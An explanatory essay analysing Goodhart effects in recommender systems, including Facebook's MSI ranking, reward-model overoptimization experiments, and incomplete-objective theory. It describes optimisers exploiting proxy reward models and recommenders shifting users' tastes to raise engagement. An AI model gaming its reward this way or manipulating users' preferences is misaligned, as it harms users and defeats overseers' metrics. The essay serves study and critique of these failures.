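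Facebook's result has another possible explanation. If the company kept adding quality terms for everyone else during those two years, the difference between the two feeds grew as well. This is less likely to explain YouTube's result because its test lasted only three months. YouTube had already seen a similar pattern in 2012, when it stopped maximising clicks alone and began to count watch time. Clicks dropped at first, but retention rose in the long run.

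Holdouts can help rule out adversarial effects but can't measure them, because they affect too few users to change publishers' incentives. Removing the quality terms for 1% of users gives publishers no reason to go back to clickbait, but removing them for everyone would. Cunningham and colleagues mention that many publishers report reacting to ranking in ways that experiments on individual users don't capture.

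### A laboratory with a known true score

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* could plot the goal directly because its researchers had built the goal themselves. A large reward model took the place of human judges, and smaller models learned to imitate its judgements. For each question, the researchers generated n answers, picked the one with the best score from a small model, and looked up its "gold" score from the large one. The average gold score followed this formula:

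gold score = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far selection has moved from ordinary answers, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen only for illustration, the formula gives:

| Answers to choose from (n) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

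The researchers found the formula using up to 1,000 answers per question, then confirmed that it held with up to 60,000. The small model's own score rises roughly in a straight line with d. They attribute the amount by which α falls short of that line's slope to the regressional effect, and β, which bends the curve down, mostly to the extremal effect. Noise that breaks their assumptions could also bend the curve.

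Even here, the curve separates only some of the effects. The researchers expect a causal effect to look much like a regressional one, because both involve selecting partly for something that doesn't improve the answer. They think adversarial effects were absent because the language models weren't capable enough to manipulate the score.

Their calculations suggest another test. If developers retrain the small model several times on the answers that selection currently favours, the extremal loss should shrink while the regressional loss stays the same. A platform could likewise collect new ratings of the posts it now ranks highest and retrain its survey model on them. If the top posts then improve a lot, the old model was probably applying patterns it had learned outside the range where they held.

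No platform can look up a true score in this way, since even a survey answer is only another proxy.

### What went wrong at Facebook

In the summer of 2018, about half a year after Facebook introduced the new ranking, people began to complain that their feeds were getting worse. A new ranking changes the selection of posts immediately, so the timing fits an extremal effect, in which the posts expected to get the most comments were often arguments. An internal analysis from 2019 also suggests this effect, since it found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to score badly on Facebook's own measure of quality.

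The 2018 holdout counts against this explanation. Slightly more people reported the highest level of satisfaction with the new ranking than with the old one, which would be surprising if the new ranking had clearly made feeds worse. The decline may have affected users with either ranking, because publishers had already adapted or because Facebook's reputation was suffering over Russia's use of the platform in the 2016 election. An extremal effect is still the best-supported of the four, though only weakly. It could have made feeds worse for people who saw many public posts, while others enjoyed hearing more from friends. To settle this, we would need separate summer survey results for users with the old and the new ranking.

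The case for an extremal effect is stronger for toxic reshares. The harm was concentrated at the far end of the scale, among posts that had passed through many reshares or that Facebook expected would. When the company reduced the weight of downstream reactions for civic and health posts, false content fell in early tests. If those tests were short, creators had little time to respond, so changing the selection of posts was enough to reduce false content.

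The main rival explanation is an adversarial effect. According to Hagey and Horwitz, the data scientist who proposed limiting deep reshares in April 2019 wrote that political operatives and publishers said they relied more on "negativity and sensationalism" because of recent changes that favoured reshares. Both effects could have contributed. Reshares may also never have been a good proxy, since many people in Facebook's survey before the launch placed little value on having their posts reshared. Ratings of randomly chosen posts, sorted by number of reshares, would help test this. If ratings rise over the first few reshares and then fall, the effect is extremal. If they fall from the first reshare onwards, reshares were never a good proxy.

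An adversarial effect best explains the case of the political parties, and the evidence for it is the strongest of the four cases. Parties in several countries described the same response, and one estimated how far its own posts had shifted. Lars Backstrom, who oversaw the ranking, told Hagey and Horwitz that any optimisation has "some ways that it gets exploited or taken advantage of". Many parties in Central and Eastern Europe told Nina Jankowicz, who studied media and democracy there, that the change made it harder to reach their supporters through Facebook pages. Some may have turned to anger to win back lost reach.

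But politics may have been getting nastier anyway, and parties had a reason to blame Facebook. We lack a dated collection of everything these parties published, on Facebook and elsewhere, from before and after 2018. Facebook could also have compared countries. By April 2020 it was already reducing the role of downstream reactions in a few places, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. If parties there became less hostile than similar parties in countries without the change, a general trend in politics would be unlikely to explain the difference. Finding comparable countries would be hard, though, because of the conflicts in Ethiopia and Myanmar.

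The lack of a gain in wellbeing looks most like a causal Goodhart effect. James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, said the company had hoped that prioritizing engagement would bring people closer together. The new ranking produced more comments than the old one would have, but no measurable gain in wellbeing. Alternatively, there may have been a benefit that the 2018 survey missed, either because the benefit was too small or because the holdout group shared in it. Facebook could have run an experiment on whole groups of friends to help distinguish these explanations, but it did not.

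## Failures that are not Goodhart effects

Every explanation so far assumes that Facebook wanted its users to be better off but pursued that goal in the wrong way. By Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, the failure is a Goodhart effect only if the company sincerely held that goal, the proxy once tracked it, and optimisation broke the link. If one of these conditions fails, the usual remedies may be useless. For instance, a better survey won't help if the company would ignore the answers.

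### A proxy that never worked

Counting an angry reaction as five likes was a reasonable way for Facebook to measure how strongly people react. As a sign of meaningful contact, the angry emoji was wrong from the first day, at least for most public posts. (An angry emoji under a friend's news that her landlord has evicted her is a kind of support.)

Whether the failure of emoji reactions as a proxy is a Goodhart effect depends on whether the proxy is the total number of reactions or the number of one emoji. Suppose each "love" reaction goes with +1 point of value to readers and each "angry" with −1. A typical post with 27 loves and 1 angry has 28 reactions and a value of 26. A post attacking a politician, with 20 loves and 300 angries, has 320 reactions and a value of −280. The total tracks value among ordinary posts but fails among posts with the most reactions, which is an extremal effect.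 The number of angry reactions is a bad sign on both posts, however hard the platform optimises, so its failure is not a Goodhart effect. Reducing a proxy's weight helps if it fails only at high values, but any positive weight on a proxy that was never valid does harm.

A number can also measure something different from its label. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes research by Mullainathan and Obermeyer on which items in a medical record best predict a stroke. Accidental injuries and colonoscopies were among the best predictors, although neither makes sense as a cause. The records showed who had seen a doctor, had the tests and received a billing code for stroke, so the model mostly identified people who use health care a lot. A count of comments may likewise identify people who like writing comments.

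Docherty and Biega doubt that engagement could be a universal proxy for wellbeing. On what they call structural accounts, wellbeing depends heavily on income, housing, pollution and access to health care, and commenting more does not change any of these. This is a good argument against inferring a person's wellbeing from their activity, but a ranking metric only has to track the difference the feed makes to wellbeing. Burke and Kraut's results on personal messages from close friends suggest that part of what MSI counted did track the goal.

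The best way to check whether a proxy was ever valid is to look at data from before anyone optimised it. No such data exist for Facebook's feed, because Facebook had ranked posts by predicted engagement for years before 2018. Ratings of randomly chosen posts are the nearest substitute, although users may already have learned to write posts that the old ranking favoured.

### More than one goal

A company can also measure everything correctly and still choose the feed that is worse for its users. Suppose one feed scores 50 on wellbeing and 80 on activity, and another scores 60 and 65. A company that weights both equally will choose the first, with 130 points against 125. Its users then have 10 points less wellbeing than the second feed would have given them, even though no proxy has failed.

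One way to recognise a failure that is not a Goodhart effect is to ask whether the company would have acted differently if it could have observed its goal directly. In a Goodhart effect, it would have, because it was mistaken about how well it was meeting the goal. Facebook's choice of a weaker demotion for posts that users would call "bad for the world" looks more like a trade-off, because the team knew that this choice left more objectionable posts in the feed.

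Zuckerberg's refusal to accept a material loss of MSI is harder to interpret. He was protecting the business if he thought of MSI as engagement, or what he took to be the users' interest if he thought it measured meaningful contact between friends.

The best defence of the executives is that they believed the two aims coincided. Facebook's training video said they did, and Google made a similar claim about YouTube in 2012. Thomas and Uminsky quote its blog: "If viewers are watching more YouTube, it signals to us that they're happier". Someone who believes this can pursue watch time and sincerely want happy viewers, so a Goodhart effect is possible after all. Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, says watch time came to reward conspiracy theories, because viewers who believe the rest of the media is lying keep watching YouTube.

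A company's sincerity is easier to judge by how it responds to evidence against its belief. Facebook's 2018 survey found no gain in wellbeing, and the company kept the metric. That alone doesn't show insincerity, since the survey could have missed a small gain. But Facebook readily dropped the weight on the angry emoji, which didn't reduce activity, and weakened another change that did reduce it. Most likely, MSI began partly as a mistake and keeping it became more of a choice as the evidence came in.

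### A new goal under the old name

In the Retentive Relevance study, "worth your time" answers did not improve predictions of who would return the next day. A company that chose its survey by this test would drop that question, even if it came closer to what users mean by a good video, and keep the question most closely related to return. If the company then called the answers "user value", it would have changed its goal without anyone deciding to. The survey would still measure what the company selected it to measure, so optimisation would not have caused the failure.

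Returning may itself be evidence of value, though. People seldom go back to a restaurant they disliked, and someone who says they would return for more videos like this one has at least thought about it. Answers about returning also agreed fairly well with "worth your time" answers, so they reflect more than habit.

This evidence is stronger when people can easily stay away. Thomas and Uminsky object that companies collect such numbers in environments designed to be addictive. They cite the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who compares recommendation systems to a school cafeteria that has noticed children's taste for sugar, fat and salt and keeps loading the next plate. If children return to the only cafeteria in the building, that is weak evidence that the food is good. The experiments in which people left Facebook also support this objection, since those who quit felt slightly better on average.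 A company could learn more by asking people who have been away for a week which kinds of post they missed.

### Goods that the metric leaves out

A proxy may perfectly measure some of the things people value and ignore the rest. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies when this leads to disaster. In the paper's model, people care about several goods, but the system's objective includes only some of them. The goods compete for limited resources, such as a user's attention, so the system can't increase all of them forever.

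Their example is a content feed with four goods: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. Overall value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The company puts revenue and engagement quality in its metric because wellbeing is extremely hard to measure. The feed starts out chronological or random, with plenty of diversity and wellbeing. The table shows one possible path, with illustrative starting values.

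| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and wellbeing, each | Metric | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the metric and overall value rise together, because the company gives up a little diversity for a lot of revenue. After the second row the exchange is no longer worthwhile, and gaining the last 0.14 points on the metric lowers overall value by 1.86 points.

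The loss stops there because, with squares, pushing wellbeing below zero frees no more room. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's general theorem assumes that cutting a good always frees room for others. They prove that, under certain conditions, optimising any fixed, incomplete metric eventually brings overall value below any given level.

The theorem's conditions are demanding. The metric has to increase with every good it includes, and the system has to push it as high as it can go. Moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state of the world that is either impossible or bad, which tends to be true when each extra unit of a good adds less value or requires giving up more of the others. At least one omitted good must also be able to fall far enough that losing more of it outweighs the gains elsewhere, and the theorem doesn't apply if people never reach that point.

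Real platforms probably don't fully meet the last condition. A user whose wellbeing keeps falling will eventually delete the app, and the company will lose revenue, which its metric does include. That limits the damage, but a decline like the one in the table is still possible because people put up with a lot before they leave.

This is still a Goodhart effect if the company wants all four goods, because the metric tracked overall value until the company optimised for it. But if the company never cared about diversity, nothing went wrong by its own standards, and the complaint is about its goal. Some of the losses after 2018 may be of this second kind. Facebook told publishers in advance that they would lose readers, so it had already accepted harms such as a local newspaper laying off reporters.

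Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that changing the metric along the way can help. At each stage, the metric should include the goods that add the most value for the room they take up. In the table's first row, a little more revenue or quality adds about seven times as much value for its room as a little more diversity or wellbeing, so the company started with the right metric. In the second row all four are equal, and the company should stop. This works only if the system wastes nothing and moves slowly compared with the revisions to the metric. If the system may destroy one good for a negligible gain in another, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once.

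Another remedy is to hold the omitted goods constant, so that any gain on the metric is a real gain. Combining the two methods reaches the best possible state, but a platform can't easily use either. To hold wellbeing constant, or to know when it has become the scarcest good, the company would have to measure wellbeing, which it left out of the metric because it was hard to measure.

Thomas and Uminsky recommend using many metrics, without combining them into one score, alongside users' own descriptions of their experience. This is sound advice for managers judging a launch, but a feed has to rank posts, so somebody still has to decide how much each good counts.

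### People who adopt the number as their aim

In the cases so far, what users want has stayed the same. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes how a metric can change it. A person starts with values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Their surroundings offer a simplified version, often a number, which they adopt unchanged and which comes to dominate their decisions in that part of life. Nguyen tells of two people on a long European holiday who refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps for their Fitbits. He also writes that people join Twitter to have fun and meet others, and end up caring more about likes and followers.

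Using a number as a guide isn't capture as long as the person occasionally checks whether it still serves what they care about. Responding to a reward isn't capture either. When a magazine began ranking American law schools, many schools gave up missions such as helping local minority communities, because a lower rank meant fewer donations and applicants. Nguyen attributes this to perverse incentives, since administrators could do it without changing their values. But many prospective students came to want the highest-ranked school for its own sake. BuzzFeed's staff were like the administrators, because they disliked the posts that Facebook rewarded.

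Snapchat's streaks look like a good test case. The app counts how many days in a row two friends have sent each other a photo or video. The count may be a fair sign of closeness at first, but two people can keep it going for a year by exchanging pictures of a dark ceiling.

The evidence that streaks capture people's values is thin. *Why did we lose our snapchat streak?*, an interview study, found that adolescents talk to one another about starting, keeping and losing a streak partly to support the game and partly to limit any harm to their friendships. Someone who worries about that harm still cares about more than the number. *Snapchat streaks* (van Essen and Van Ouytsel, 2023) examined how streaks relate to fear of missing out, problematic smartphone use and self-control in early adolescence. Even a strong link with fear of missing out wouldn't establish capture, because a girl who fears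 losing a friend over a broken streak still cares about the friend.

Snapchat could learn more by hiding the count from a random half of pairs and seeing whether they keep writing. If they do, friendship was probably their main reason for writing. If they stop, they may have cared mainly about the number, or they may just have needed the reminder, so the researchers would also have to ask them whether they missed each other's messages.

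Value capture is closely related to the cobra effect. In Manheim and Garrabrant's formula for that effect, an agent's new goal is their old goal plus the regulator's metric. When capture is complete, only the metric is left. If a user sends empty pictures to keep up a streak while she still wants closeness, she produces a causal Goodhart effect herself. Once she wants only the streak, the pictures give her what she wants, so comparing the number with her current aims will not reveal a problem.

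Nguyen argues that value capture is harmful because it can leave people with goals that suit them badly. When he took up rock climbing and tried to advance on the standard difficulty scale, he was miserable. He began to look for elegant climbs instead, and enjoyed himself. A person who takes a number as given doesn't make that kind of adjustment. Nguyen doesn't think value capture is always wrong, since a ready-made goal can motivate people.

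Companies can also be captured by a metric. In what Nguyen calls *application capture*, people still describe their values as before but use the metric to decide whether they have lived up to them. This may describe Facebook better than either sincerity or hypocrisy does, since its managers could talk honestly about wellbeing and still judge each launch by MSI. But they also revised the metric's weights several times, which is some evidence against capture, because people do the same when they keep a proxy under control.

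### Systems that change what people like

A recommender system can also raise its metric by changing users' tastes. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content exists for them. A system trained to maximise long-term engagement therefore has an incentive to move people towards those tastes. Ordinary engagement metrics can't detect this, so a system that replaced all of someone's preferences would still score well if she stayed engaged.

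Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users whose tastes were directions on a circle. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably and so were easier to keep engaged. One recommender maximised engagement at each step, a second maximised it over the long run, and a third also maximised long-run engagement but lost points for shifting people's tastes. They scored each user's choices by her tastes at the time, by her original tastes, and by the tastes she would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

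| Recommender | Current tastes | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run system scores best by users' tastes at the time and worst by the other two standards. The penalty corrects this but reduces engagement by nearly 30%, a loss few companies would accept willingly.

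These figures don't measure how much real platforms change people. Carroll and colleagues built the simulation so that the long-run system could gain from shifting tastes, and they say that not every real setting is like that. The original tastes also aren't necessarily better. Someone who discovers jazz through a recommendation has changed, and few people would want a system that prevented it.

Survey answers can shift in the same way. Suppose a woman who loves cooking videos rates her feed 4 out of 5 in January. After a year of seeing celebrity gossip, she has come to like it, and in December she rates a feed full of it 4.5. She would have rated that feed 2 in January. Her answers are honest, and the survey would record an improvement. A platform could detect the shift by asking two groups of users whose feeds are ranked differently to rate the same set of videos, although that wouldn't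 show which group had better taste.

This fits Manheim and Garrabrant's causal category if the goal is to satisfy the tastes people had in January, because the system has raised the metric by acting on something other than the goal. If the goal is to satisfy people as they are now, the goal has risen along with the metric and there is no Goodhart effect. Their model treats the goal as a fixed function of the state of the world, so it provides no way to choose between these goals once people's standards have changed.

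Calling this a fifth kind of Goodhart effect would be misleading, because the other four are ways a proxy can diverge from a goal, and here it is unclear what the goal is. It would be more useful for a company to say before an experiment whose judgement it will accept, such as the judgement of users who had the old ranking.

### Criticisms of the taxonomy

The regressional effect is arguably not what Goodhart had in mind. Thomas and Uminsky recount that in the early 1970s central banks tried to control inflation by targeting measures that had a stable relationship with it, and in most cases the relationship then broke down. Noise in a survey does not break the relationship in this way. If the errors are bell-shaped, a higher prediction means as much at the top of the range as in the middle, and the correlation falls among the selected posts only because they are so alike. Similarly, hours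 of training hardly predict who wins an Olympic final because all the finalists train a lot, but training still improves performance.

Manheim and Garrabrant admit that their categories don't match what Goodhart and others originally discussed. They include the regressional effect because any inexact metric produces it. Keeping it is also useful in practice. A team that reports several times its real gain has made a serious error, whatever we call it, and we need to know how much noise alone would explain before blaming anything else. With heavy-tailed errors, the relationship between the metric and the goal can also break down at the highest scores. But when the errors are light-tailed and the goal still rises, the measurement is merely imperfect, and calling this a "Goodhart effect" overstates the problem.

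"Adversarial" has the opposite problem of covering too much. Thomas and Uminsky describe how English hospitals responded to a target for emergency department waiting times. Some cancelled operations to free up staff, some kept patients waiting in ambulances, and some put stretchers in hallways and called them beds. In official figures, 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients said they were. Cancelling operations gives up something valuable that the target doesn't measure, while relabelling a stretcher changes only the record. An inspector could catch the relabelling, but stopping the cancellations would require a second target.

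The adversarial category also differs in kind from the others. Regressional, extremal and causal effects describe how a proxy diverges from a goal, while "adversarial" describes who is responsible. Manheim and Garrabrant partly address this by separating Campbell's law from cobra effects, and by saying that other agents work through the same mechanisms as the regulator. One can therefore identify both the mechanism and the agent responsible for each failure. Fake likes, for example, are a causal effect produced by a spammer.

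Who is responsible for a failure still matters because people, unlike noise, react to remedies. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) treats finding a metric closer to the goal and stopping people from gaming the remaining gap as separate problems. A platform that counts at most 100 comments per thread may have permanently fixed an extremal effect. But if the long threads came from a page that wanted reach, the page can start ten threads of 100 comments each.
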